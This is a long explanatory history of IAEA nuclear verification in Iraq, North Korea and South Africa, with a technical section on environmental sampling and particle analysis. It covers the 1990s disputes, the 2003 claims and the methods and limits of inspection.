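Iraq was still evading questions in 1997, when inspectors asked about the role of its intelligence service, the Mukhabarat, in secret purchasing. According to the October 1997 United Nations note, Iraqi officials first denied that the Mukhabarat had any role. When inspectors showed them Iraqi documents that proved otherwise, they said its part had been so small that they had forgotten it.

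Inspectors also wanted to know whether foreigners had offered to help the weapons program. An Iraqi official told them in 1996 that he kept a file on such offers and would share it. For months the person in charge of the file was on vacation or sick leave, and in July 1997 Iraq announced the file no longer existed. The Action Team's leader described this to the Security Council that November, in a briefing attached to Annan's *Letter Dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General* (1997).

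In the same briefing he described a government committee, chaired by Tariq Aziz, that Iraq had mentioned in May 1997. Its job had been to minimize the effects of Iraq's violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When inspectors asked for details, Iraq replied that the committee had never existed. The IAEA kept pursuing the matter because such a committee might still have been directing the concealment.

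### What the IAEA could and could not exclude

Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate reported in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997) that 34 IAEA teams carried out 573 inspections between May 1991 and July 1997, taking 5,057 person-days. That is about 800 person-days a year, whereas ordinary safeguards limit inspections of a typical reactor to 50 inspector-days a year.

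These figures do not include routine monitoring, for which the IAEA kept a group in Baghdad from August 1994. By August 1998 this group had made almost 1,500 inspections, most of them without notice. It went beyond the old nuclear sites, and in the final year 66 of its 473 inspections were at places inspectors had never seen before. Together with UNSCOM, it also made about 85 visits to what it called "capable" sites, which had the equipment or skills for weapons work but no evidence of it. Inspectors found no sign of prohibited activity at any of them.

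In October 1997, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had no indication that Iraq had ever built a nuclear weapon or produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material. It also had no indication that Iraq could still produce such material in useful amounts.

The IAEA based this judgment on what it called a "technically coherent picture" of the program. Inspectors checked whether documents, interviews, purchases and buildings were consistent with one another, and whether the plants matched in capacity. Iraq's main facilities appeared to match, and the two electromagnetic plants could together have made about 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year from natural uranium, enough for one bomb of the type Iraq planned. If Iraq had built a feed plant several times larger than these two plants needed, inspectors would have had reason to look for a third.

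This method has an obvious weakness, which the IAEA acknowledged. A second, self-contained set of facilities would not disturb the picture at all. The agency also warned that finding "no indication" of something was not the same as showing that it did not exist. In the IAEA's 1998 report to its member states, it listed what its inspectors might miss:

- centrifuge parts and copies of weapons documents
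- weapons design work on computers
- a small group of linked centrifuges
- weapons-usable material from abroad

Everything on this list is small or easy to disguise. The IAEA was most worried about the last item, ready-made material, because with it Iraq would not have needed the large plants that inspectors were best at finding. FAS includes a harsher assessment from 1998 that if Iraq had obtained the material, it might under some circumstances have built a bomb before inspectors noticed.

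The Action Team's leader told the Council that some uncertainty was inevitable, and that how much to accept was a political question, not a technical one. Iraq wanted the Council to accept the uncertainty immediately. It complained that the IAEA kept raising minor points just before each six-monthly report, and so avoided saying that Iraq had complied. It also pointed out that inspectors had taken nearly all the program's papers, so Iraqi scientists had to write much of the declaration from memory. This second complaint seems fair, but the IAEA had good reason to keep asking questions, since Iraq had dismissed many earlier ones that turned out to matter.

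### The end of inspections in 1998

On August 5, 1998, Iraq partly suspended its cooperation. It would still allow inspections at the sites it routinely declared and let the IAEA collect environmental samples, but it would not allow visits to any other site or any further investigation of the old program.

This would have partly returned inspectors to their position before 1991. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as Director General, told the Security Council that the remaining inspections provided much less assurance. The Council called Iraq's decision "totally unacceptable".

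The inspectors left altogether on December 16, just before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. The IAEA's explanation, reproduced by the British disarmament group the Acronym Institute, was that UNSCOM had decided to withdraw its staff and the nuclear inspectors depended on UNSCOM's logistics. Iraq did not let inspectors back in for almost four years.

The IAEA tried to follow events in Iraq from outside. From late 1999 it could buy high-resolution satellite images, and from May 2002 it reviewed contracts for exports to Iraq, looking for goods that a secret program could use. Baute found that neither source could show what was happening in the country. Defectors told alarming stories, but nobody could check them without going to the places they described.

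As a result, people who knew the earlier program well could reasonably fear that Iraq was still pursuing a weapon. Albright, who had taken part in the inspections, warned in October 2002 that Iraq might be making steady progress toward a weapon, but acknowledged that no evidence had emerged that it had acquired the material for one.

### The false alarm before the 2003 war

Inspectors returned in November 2002, as the United States was threatening to invade Iraq. UNMOVIC was now responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The IAEA's team had grown to more than 20 professional staff, and it had built databases of Iraqi sites, equipment and scientists while inspections were suspended. By March 7, 2003, it had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites. Kelley writes that Iraq had completely reversed its earlier behavior and was cooperating extensively in the hope of delaying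 an attack.

American officials cited two main pieces of evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the officials thought were for centrifuges, and it had supposedly sought uranium from Niger. On March 7, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the documents behind the Niger story were not authentic. The IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its program, although he wanted more time to investigate the years without inspections. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

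After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It had even better access than the inspectors had been given, because it could question captured officials and read government files. In 2004 it reported that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear program in 1991. It found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the program, and it judged that Iraq's ability to do so had decayed since 1991. The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to recover the capability to make weapons of mass destruction once sanctions were gone.

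The IAEA's warnings about what it might have missed were justified too. In 2003 the former head of the centrifuge program, Mahdi Obeidi, gave American officials a set of centrifuge parts and drawings that he had buried in his Baghdad garden in 1991. Inspectors had not found them in about eight years of work in Iraq, despite having the strongest powers any inspectors have ever had. But the buried parts fell far short of a working enrichment plant, and inspectors had been right that Iraq no longer had one.

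### Why true denials failed

Iraq denied having a nuclear program in April 1991, when it was lying, and again in 2002, when it was telling the truth. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes the problem this created for Iraq's leaders. If they kept denying their past programs, sanctions would stay in place. But each further admission also made it less likely that sanctions would end, because it exposed an earlier lie and suggested that there was more to find.

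In May 1997, for example, the IAEA asked Iraq for a summary of what its nuclear program had achieved. Iraq refused because it feared that a summary would lead to more questions and delay the end of sanctions, but it informally offered to write one after the Council had closed the nuclear file. The refusal made inspectors more suspicious. Iraq gave in the following year, and the IAEA found the summary consistent with what it already knew.

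Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraq's leaders did not fully control the people who carried out their orders. In a description of her later archival work, she notes that officials also disagreed about what to disclose and what to deny. Foreign governments could easily mistake the resulting confusion for a plan.

By 1998 Iraq and UNSCOM were arguing over who had the burden of proof. Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had forbidden weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused. The Security Council had required Iraq to disclose everything and inspectors to verify the disclosure, and only Iraq had access to the most important information. UNSCOM's position was reasonable, given that Iraq had destroyed its equipment in secret and lied about it. But it left Iraq with no way to prove that it had complied, because Iraq could not produce records that it had never kept, and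 no search could rule out that something was still hidden.

It is less clear how much this distrust contributed to the war. Baute partly blames the IAEA for not publicizing its results. By 2002 many of the officials who had followed its work in the 1990s had moved to other jobs, and politicians paid more attention to television than to technical reports. Historians also disagree about the American motive. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a survey of the debate in *Texas National Security Review*, divides scholars into two camps. One holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and their possible links to terrorists. The other holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second camp is right, even a clean and believable inspection record might not have prevented the invasion.

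## Testing first declarations in North Korea and South Africa, 1991 to 1994

While the Action Team worked in Iraq, the IAEA also had to check the first declarations of two states that had run nuclear plants for years without full inspections. South Africa's comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force in September 1991 and North Korea's in April 1992. Each government then had to send the IAEA an initial report listing its nuclear material. Inspectors could measure the listed material, but to judge whether the list was complete, they had to work out how much material the plants had made before any inspector arrived. The Security Council had given the inspectors no special powers in either country.

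### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea submitted its initial report on May 4, 1992. It declared a small reactor at Yongbyon and a "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was really a large, nearly finished reprocessing plant. It said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements. Rosenthal and colleagues put the declared amount at less than 100 grams, about 1 percent of a significant quantity.

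When Blix visited that month, he asked whether North Korea had ever run a pilot reprocessing plant. Officials said the country had gone straight from a laboratory experiment in the 1970s, which produced a few grams, to building the huge plant he was looking at.

Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and of the liquid waste from the plant. They also took swipes from the inside of its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets used to handle plutonium. North Korea had no clear duty to allow the swipes. Former officials told the PNNL interviewers that the North Koreans agreed because they did not know how much the IAEA could learn from the swipes. The agency had only just acquired the technique, for its work in Iraq.

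The longer uranium fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier isotopes in its plutonium. Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should therefore match each other, and both should match the time the fuel spent in the reactor. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea's samples failed both comparisons. Blix told the Security Council, in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that did not match. There should therefore be other waste matching the declared plutonium, and other plutonium matching the declared waste.

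Inspectors could also check when North Korea had separated the plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes nearly all the americium, because it is a different chemical element. From that day, new americium builds up in the plutonium at a known rate. Americium-241 itself has a half-life of about 430 years, so over a few years almost none of it disappears. If *R* is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, then:

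*years since separation = 20.6 × ln(1 + R)*

The number 20.6 is the half-life of plutonium-241 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. For a sample measured in mid-1992, the formula gives these dates:

| Americium-241 atoms per 100 plutonium-241 atoms | Date of separation |
|---|---|
| 5 | mid-1991 |
| 10 | mid-1990 |
| 16 | mid-1989 |

If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, every sample should have given roughly that date. Clearly different dates would mean that it had separated plutonium more than once. The dates can be wrong if separation leaves some americium in the plutonium, which makes it look older, or if workers mix old and new batches, which gives a date in between. Swipe samples help with mixing because dust from separate batches can remain on a glove box after the batches have been combined.

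The IAEA concluded that North Korea had run several reprocessing campaigns, but it could not tell how much plutonium they had produced. A trace from a ten-gram batch can have the same composition as a trace from a ten-kilogram batch, so Blix could only say that the missing plutonium might amount to grams or kilograms. The United States suspected kilograms. It believed that North Korea might have unloaded the reactor's entire core in 1989 and reprocessed it.

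### The two waste sites

Inspectors needed the rest of the waste to estimate the quantity. The waste is much harder to hide than the plutonium. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that reprocessing produces about 200 cubic meters of waste per kilogram.

The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two apparent waste stores at Yongbyon. One was a building near the reprocessing plant. When IAEA officials visited it briefly in September 1992, their hosts said it had one story, and the officials saw some military equipment inside. Images taken during construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Images from that autumn showed a waste store at the other site being covered with earth. The access road had disappeared, and new trees and shrubs had appeared. The layout closely resembled that of a waste site inspectors already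 knew at Tuwaitha in Iraq.

Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept than a special inspection. After two months of talks failed, he formally requested a special inspection on February 9, 1993. The IAEA had carried out only one before, in Romania, at the request of a new government that wanted to clear up its predecessor's activities.

North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from another country. The IAEA replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that it could not ignore evidence about where the missing waste might be. This was a strong answer, since inspectors had begun to notice the inconsistencies in July 1992, about two months before IAEA officials visited the building. The IAEA also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets.

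Later that February, the IAEA showed the images to its Board of Governors in a closed session. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the Board as "stunned to silence". The Board had previously held that the IAEA should not use information that some member states could not provide. Richard Hooper, a senior IAEA official at the time, told the PNNL interviewers that the Board's acceptance of such information mattered more than its support for the special inspection, which the IAEA already had the authority to request.

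The Board called on North Korea to admit the inspectors. On March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. On April 1 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. The vote was 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to an account on a United Nations website.

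### The reactor core

North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, 1993, one day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. It then claimed a unique status, under which inspectors could do little more than service their cameras and seals. In September it demanded that the IAEA apologize for the special inspection request and discipline the staff responsible, as described in the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993).

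By December the dispute had also damaged inspections of the plants North Korea had declared. The IAEA told its Board that it could no longer give meaningful assurance about those plants. At the reprocessing plant, cameras had stopped recording for periods and inspectors found broken seals. Radiation measurements and early sample results from spring 1994 gave no sign that the plant had processed recently irradiated fuel.

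Measuring the fuel still in the reactor could settle much of the argument. North Korea said this fuel was the original core, in which case the rods should show the effects of all the years the reactor had run. If North Korea had replaced the core in 1989, the rods would show much less exposure, and a whole core of spent fuel would be missing. The IAEA wanted to select certain rods during refueling, keep them apart and measure them later. It had to know where each rod had been in the core, because exposure varies with position.

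In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without these measures. The IAEA warned that the chance to secure the rods would be gone within days, and the Security Council urged North Korea to preserve that chance. North Korea accepted none of the three methods the IAEA offered, and by early June the chance was gone. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) calls the loss irreversible. Inspectors could be reasonably confident that nobody was diverting the newly unloaded fuel, but they had lost the best remaining record of what had happened to any earlier fuel.

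On June 13 North Korea withdrew from the IAEA. The crisis eased after former U.S. President Jimmy Carter met North Korea's president, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its main nuclear plants under IAEA supervision in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. It could delay satisfying the IAEA about its initial report, but had to do so before key parts for the new reactors arrived.

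The freeze put the plutonium plants out of use but didn't settle whether North Korea's first declaration was accurate. In 1999 the IAEA was still trying to get North Korea to preserve the information needed to check it. In December 2002 North Korea disabled the cameras and seals. The IAEA reported in 2005 that North Korea had never let it verify the declaration.

### South Africa's production records

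South Africa's initial report included several hundred kilograms of enriched uranium. A pilot plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, had produced highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989, and the IAEA had never inspected it. Inspectors had to find out whether the plant had made more than South Africa declared.

They began with the uranium-235. Enrichment moves these atoms around but does not create any, so the amounts should balance:

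*uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses*

The balance did not come out right. A likely reason was that the plant's managers had measured the enriched product carefully but had paid little attention to the depleted uranium, which was worth almost nothing to them. An error of only 0.02 percentage points in the measured uranium-235 content of 100 tonnes of depleted uranium would put the balance off by 20 kilograms, nearly a significant quantity.

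The team therefore also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced. It used records of electricity consumption, shutdowns, and which parts of the plant were running when. A breakdown from August 1979 to July 1981, for example, should appear in all of them. Safeguards agreements require operators to keep records for only five years, but South Africa had kept many from as far back as the mid-1970s. Hooper told PNNL that the team reconstructed 15 years of operations with hand calculators.

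The records were useful only if they were genuine. South Africa would not let the IAEA take them out of the country, but it let inspectors remove samples. Laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, tested the samples, and their results agreed with the dates on the documents. Hooper had never doubted the records, because he had come to recognize the habits of the people who wrote them and thought nobody could fake those habits.

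In September 1992 the team reported no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, although the balances at the pilot plant and at a larger plant making low-enriched uranium still showed discrepancies (IAEA, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities*, 1992). Over the next year the team examined thousands more documents, including technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the pilot plant, and this greatly reduced the discrepancy there. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made. The IAEA gave no figure for the discrepancy that remained at the pilot plant, and it had not yet resolved the one at the larger plant.

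### The dismantled weapons

South Africa let the team visit every location it asked to see. Perricos recalls a letter promising access "anytime, anyplace". But the government would not name the foreign suppliers of uranium it had imported outside safeguards, so inspectors could not see the shipping documents.

South Africa also did not mention that it had built nuclear weapons. Inspectors had two strong clues. One was Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert. Perricos says the air force had the wrong coordinates and flew around looking for it. The team found a metal building on a concrete floor. Its hosts described the building as a store and workshop, but the concrete covered a shaft that South Africa had dug for a nuclear test. The other was Building 5000 at Pelindaba, an abandoned laboratory for chain-reaction experiments. Officials said it had been for general reactor research.

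In its 1992 report, the IAEA said it had found no evidence of nuclear testing at Vastrap. This was correct, since South Africa had abandoned the site in 1977 without using it.

On March 24, 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had built and dismantled a small nuclear arsenal. It had completed six weapons and made the uranium core for a seventh. By September 6, 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement entered into force, it had melted down the uranium and returned it to the civilian atomic energy corporation. South Africa could therefore list all the uranium in its initial report without mentioning the weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues think South Africa arguably had no duty to disclose a program it had already ended.

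They also write that the IAEA's questions about the two sites and the uranium discrepancies contributed to the decision to disclose. Perricos goes further, saying that the IAEA would have had to reveal the program if South Africa had not, because the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. His claim is hard to check. The IAEA did not raise the point in its 1992 report, though it may have preferred to press the government in private. Its inspectors also did not visit the Circle, the factory where South Africa built most of the weapons, until the day after the announcement, although it was only about 15 kilometers from Pelindaba. They could have asked to visit at any time but apparently had no reason to.

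After the announcement, the IAEA brought in weapons experts to confirm that the program was over. They matched the serial numbers on surviving parts against the weapons' logbooks and traced the highly enriched uranium back to the civilian stock. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the test shafts with sand and concrete.

The evidence was incomplete because South Africa had finished destroying most of the program's classified documents the day before the announcement and had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, concludes that states should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analyzed it.

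### Why only one case was settled

Iraq had also destroyed evidence in secret, and inspectors distrusted it for years afterward. South Africa was in a better position because inspectors could still measure its highly enriched uranium and ask former managers and workers about the missing documents. It had also come forward without being defeated in a war. Kelley notes that other governments trusted South Africa enough to let it keep the uranium under ordinary safeguards.

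North Korea may have been technically easier to verify than South Africa. Inspectors had to account for one reprocessing plant, the small power reactor and an older research reactor, whereas in South Africa they had to account for 15 years of fluctuating production at a plant with poor measurements. With North Korea's operating records, the fuel rods and samples from the two waste sites, inspectors could probably have narrowed the estimate of "grams or kilograms" of missing plutonium considerably. The samples North Korea had already given still left it under suspicion, but its refusal to provide this further evidence prevented the IAEA from finding out how much plutonium was missing.

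Both investigations started from plants the governments had declared. Rosenthal and colleagues think exposing North Korea was probably easier because the suspected activities all took place at or next to declared facilities. If North Korea had separated the extra plutonium at a secret plant elsewhere, the samples from Yongbyon might have matched its declaration.

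## Environmental sampling and particle analysis

The swipes that cast doubt on North Korea's first declaration were an early use of environmental sampling. Inspectors collect dust, soil, water, plants or air, and laboratories search the samples for traces of nuclear work. The method is very good at showing what has happened inside a building that inspectors can enter, but much worse at finding one they do not know about.

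### Why nuclear work leaves traces

Plants that handle uranium or plutonium always lose a little of it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), written for the U.S. Congress, explains that fluids under pressure seep past the seals of pumps and valves, and that whenever workers move solid material, some of it breaks into particles fine enough to pass through the best ventilation filters.

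Dust from enrichment plants is especially informative. Centrifuge plants process uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Any gas that leaks reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles, which settle on nearby surfaces. Each particle keeps the enrichment the gas had where it escaped, so dust from a single plant can include everything from depleted uranium, which has lost part of its uranium-235, to the most highly enriched uranium the plant ever made. If inspectors find highly enriched particles throughout a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel, they have strong evidence that it once made highly enriched uranium.

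Reprocessing plants leak too. Workers chop up spent fuel and dissolve it in acid, which releases gases that are hard to trap. Traces of plutonium and fission products also escape. Reactors are harder to detect this way because their fuel normally stays sealed in metal tubes.

Even thorough washing is unlikely to remove every particle from a surface, and people and air currents carry dust into corridors and adjacent rooms. A state that wants to hide its work has to clean all these places, and a laboratory may need only a few particles to detect it.

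### The Iraqi samples of 1991

On their first eight missions in Iraq, inspectors collected 464 samples of non-nuclear material, including soil, plants, water, pieces of metal, and smears from equipment and walls. Although Iraq had moved its separators before the inspectors arrived, it had not removed all the dust.

Some samples contained uranium whose isotopes matched nothing Iraq had declared. The biggest surprise was uranium far more depleted than the waste from commercial enrichment plants, which contains about 0.3 percent uranium-235. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, only electromagnetic or laser separation could have produced it. Nobody believed that Iraq was ahead of Western laser developers, but experts were also slow to accept that anyone would use a method as old and wasteful as electromagnetic separation. Inspectors later recovered parts of Iraq's electromagnetic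 separators, and uranium on one of them contained only 0.06 percent uranium-235.

The Office of Technology Assessment credits the samples with "a key part in demolishing Iraq's cover stories". Photographs of the equipment convoy also put pressure on Iraq, but the samples helped identify the enrichment method, which the inspectors' first briefing had got wrong.

IAEA staff later said that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed the program. This is plausible for Tuwaitha, where Iraq ran separators in a building close to the ones inspectors visited. But if Iraq had expected inspectors to take swipes, it might have put the separators somewhere else. Swipes at Tuwaitha would then have missed them, although the move would have made the program more expensive and perhaps easier for satellites or spies to notice.

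### From the cloth to the laboratory

Contamination ruined some of the Iraqi samples. A scientist from an American nuclear laboratory apparently carried particles from there to several Iraqi sites, where inspectors unknowingly collected them. Much of today's procedure is meant to prevent such contamination.

A standard swipe is a 10-by-10-centimeter cotton cloth, which the trade magazine Spectroscopy (2025) describes as still the most common sampling tool. In the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), David Donohue, who headed the IAEA's clean laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, describes how his staff packed the cloths into kits with gloves, bags and data sheets in a room with filtered air. They also checked that the cloths carried no uranium, plutonium or other telltale material before use.

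Two inspectors usually work together on site. One wipes the surface and the other holds the bag, and they do not swap roles that day because the one who wipes may have particles on their gloves or clothes. They take several swipes in each place and seal them in double bags. The kits and samples stay under the inspectors' control so that nobody can tamper with them.

Staff at Seibersdorf first measure the gamma rays coming through the unopened bag, which can take up to 24 hours. They also check for uranium with X-rays, which can detect less than a millionth of a gram. They use the results to decide how to handle the swipe safely and which analyses to order. They then replace the names of the country and site with a code and send swipes to partner laboratories. The IAEA had 24 partner laboratories in 11 countries in 2021, according to its *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful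 Use of Nuclear* (2021).

The code protects the inspected state's confidentiality and prevents a laboratory in, say, the United States or Russia from knowing whose dust it is measuring. The IAEA mixes in blank cloths and cloths with known amounts of nuclear material, without telling the laboratory which they are. If a laboratory reports uranium on a blank cloth, the IAEA knows something has gone wrong. If a real swipe seems to contradict a state's declaration, the IAEA can ask the laboratory to check its work, analyze a stored swipe from the same place, or send inspectors back to take more.

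This work takes time, even in an emergency. In the months before the 2003 Iraq war, Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, visited the laboratory while it was working on 10 urgent swipes from Iraq. After a week, the laboratory had preliminary results for some of them.

### Bulk and particle analysis

In bulk analysis, a laboratory dissolves the whole swipe, separates the uranium and plutonium chemically, and measures their amounts and average isotopic compositions. In particle analysis, it removes particles from the swipe and measures them one at a time.

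Measuring the average enrichment of a swipe can miss a single highly enriched particle. Suppose a swipe holds 1,000 particles of natural uranium, with 0.72 percent uranium-235, and one particle of the same size with 90 percent. The average is 0.81 percent, which a good instrument can easily distinguish from natural uranium. With 100,000 natural particles, the average is 0.721 percent. An instrument with a precision of 0.5 percent could not detect that difference, but particle analysis could still find the enriched particle.

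Bulk analysis works better when the material is spread thinly, because it uses everything on the cloth and does not depend on finding the right speck. This may be why the IAEA calls bulk analysis the more sensitive method, while the Office of Technology Assessment gives that description to particle analysis. The IAEA always orders particle analysis and often has another laboratory do a bulk analysis in parallel.

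The main difficulty in particle analysis is finding the few interesting particles among thousands of ordinary ones. In an older method, technicians fix the particles to clear plastic and put them in a nuclear reactor, where neutrons split some of the uranium-235 and plutonium-239 atoms. The fragments leave tracks in the plastic, and technicians use a microscope to follow the tracks to the particle. They then put the particle on a metal filament and heat it until its atoms evaporate and become electrically charged. A mass spectrometer separates the isotopes with a magnet, as Iraq's separators did on a much larger scale. In 1995 this second step, called thermal-ionization mass spectrometry, could measure the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 to within 0.5 percent or better, at a cost of up to several thousand dollars a sample. The whole method is slow and laborious because it requires time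 in a reactor and technicians have to pick out the particles one by one.

In secondary-ion mass spectrometry, which doesn't need a reactor, an instrument fires a beam of charged atoms at the particles to knock atoms off their surfaces. It makes one image from the uranium-235 and another from the uranium-238, and comparing the two gives the enrichment of every particle in view. Donohue describes automated runs that covered a few square millimeters and up to several thousand uranium particles.

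The newer large-geometry version has a bigger magnet, so it can separate atoms from molecules of almost the same mass. For example, a molecule made of lead-208 and aluminum-27 has the same mass number as uranium-235, and a smaller instrument can fail to distinguish them. *Nuclear safeguards*, a page by the manufacturer CAMECA, says the large-geometry instrument can get results from a few trillionths of a gram. The IAEA and some partner laboratories use such instruments.

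Electron microscopes can date a plutonium particle by its americium, as analysts did with the North Korean samples, but they can't measure enrichment because they identify elements, not isotopes. An automated search with a microscope takes four to six hours. Chemists are developing a way to dissolve material from one small spot of a swipe at a time and feed it straight into a mass spectrometer, which would map the cloth.

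### One particle of uranium

A simple calculation shows how a laboratory can learn so much from a speck of dust. Take a round particle of uranium dioxide one micrometer wide, about a hundredth of the width of a thin human hair or less. Uranium dioxide weighs about 11 grams per cubic centimeter, so:

*mass = 11 × (π/6) × (0.0001 cm)³ ≈ 6 trillionths of a gram*

Since 270 grams of uranium dioxide contain about 6 × 10²³ uranium atoms, the particle contains about 13 billion. The share that is uranium-235 depends on the material:

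| Material | Uranium-235 | Uranium-235 atoms in the particle | Uranium-238 atoms for each uranium-235 atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium | 0.3% | 40 million | 330 |
| Natural uranium | 0.72% | 90 million | 138 |
| Typical reactor fuel | 4% | 500 million | 24 |
| Weapons-grade uranium | 90% | 11.5 billion | about 0.1 |

The ratios in the last column differ so much that even a rough measurement is enough to distinguish these materials. The particle is also large enough for a full analysis. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that thermal-ionization instruments could detect uranium from only 5 million atoms but needed about 5 billion to measure all the isotopes, which is the number in a particle about 0.7 micrometers wide.

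Rarer isotopes are harder to measure precisely. An instrument counts only some of the atoms in a particle, and the random error in a count is roughly its square root. If it counted one atom in every thousand in a particle of natural uranium, it would register about 90,000 atoms of uranium-235, with an error of 0.3 percent, but only about 700 atoms of uranium-234, with an error of nearly 4 percent.

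Uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so its presence means the uranium has been in a reactor. If inspectors find it at an enrichment plant, the plant has handled uranium recovered from spent fuel, and somebody has probably separated plutonium too. The share of uranium-234 can help identify the enrichment method, because electromagnetic and laser methods separate it from uranium-235, while other methods enrich the two together. For plutonium, analysts measure plutonium-240, one of the heavier isotopes that build up in a reactor. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little of it.

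### The field trials and routine use

After Iraq, the IAEA tested environmental sampling in 12 field trials in 11 volunteer countries. Most of the trials confirmed what the host governments had declared. The results were reassuring, but the trials were not a hard test because the inspectors already knew what each site did.

Two results were more convincing because they revealed facts the inspectors had not known. At Lucas Heights in Australia, inspectors took swipes in a building where scientists had dismantled a small centrifuge program 14 years earlier. The samples still contained enriched and depleted uranium, and some was more depleted than Australia's records suggested, because the scientists had first tested the centrifuges with uranium that was already depleted. At the Oak Ridge enrichment plant in Tennessee, samples contained plutonium, which an enrichment plant does not make. It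 had arrived years earlier as an impurity in reprocessed uranium from the Hanford plutonium works.

The trials also showed that inspectors do not have to reach the machines themselves. At Pelindaba in South Africa, swipes from the process halls, from side rooms and from outside the buildings gave similar results. Over longer distances, the range depended on the type of plant:

- In Sweden, inspectors detected cobalt-60 from reactors in coastal samples up to 20 kilometers away.
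- Near the British reprocessing plant at Dounreay, plants growing 30 kilometers away contained clear traces.
- Off Japan, the sea had diluted the traces so much that the samples were of limited use.

Dounreay was a very large source, and inspectors probably could not detect a small secret plant from as far away.

Some results remained unexplained. Cesium in a Hungarian river could have come from a leaking reactor or from the Chernobyl accident. At another site, a single particle of 30 percent enriched uranium had no connection to any known work, and a visitor may have brought it in. Such cases are a good reason not to accuse a state based on one particle.

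In 1995 the IAEA told its Board of Governors that it already had the legal authority to take samples at places open to its inspectors. Some governments were uneasy, and operators feared that dust might reveal trade secrets and that news of plutonium outside a plant would alarm the public even if the amount was harmless. In June the Board took note of the IAEA's plan to go ahead, on the understanding that the agency would consult states about their concerns. Inspectors began with enrichment plants and with hot cells, the shielded rooms in which workers handle highly radioactive material, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996). These first swipes gave inspectors a baseline for recognizing new activity later. The IAEA expected to have trained about 100 inspectors in sampling by the end of September 1996. Sampling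 at other locations had to wait until the Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997.

By 2021 the IAEA had collected about 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries, and its laboratories were analyzing over 400 a year on average. The clean laboratory cost about three million dollars to build and another two million to equip, which is little compared with the cost of a nuclear plant.

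### What swipes can miss

A swipe can show that a particle was present, but not how it got there. Enriched uranium dust on a machine may come from work done in the building or from the machine's previous owner. Iran later gave the second explanation for particles on its imported centrifuge equipment. To test such a claim, inspectors need samples or records from the supplier, who may not want to provide them. The Office of Technology Assessment also warns that a state might spread contamination to confuse inspectors, although this would invite a larger search.

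A state can defeat environmental sampling by cleaning thoroughly enough, which may mean replacing floors, repainting walls, removing soil or demolishing the building. This sometimes fails. Inspectors in Syria still collected uranium particles at a site the government had razed. But even incomplete cleaning leaves inspectors with fewer particles and less idea of where each one came from. A small, carefully built enrichment plant with good filters may also release very little to begin with.

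Some important work leaves no nuclear traces. A workshop that makes centrifuge rotors and spins them empty has no uranium to leak, and neither does a finished enrichment plant that has never operated. Iraq's half-built plants at Ash Sharqat and Al Furat would have been poor targets for swipe sampling in 1990, even if inspectors had been allowed in.

The biggest limitation is that inspectors have to choose where to wipe. They need a reason to suspect a building and permission to enter it, or at least to get close.

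### Why wide-area sampling is not routine

Inspectors would have to sample whole regions to find a plant without knowing where it is. Rivers are the easiest place to start because they collect material from a large area, their sediment can preserve a record of several years, and inspectors can follow a trace upstream. In the 1990s the IAEA took samples at 50 river stations in Iraq every two years. But the operators of a small plant can hold back its liquid waste, and in dry areas there may not be enough rain to wash fallen particles into a river.

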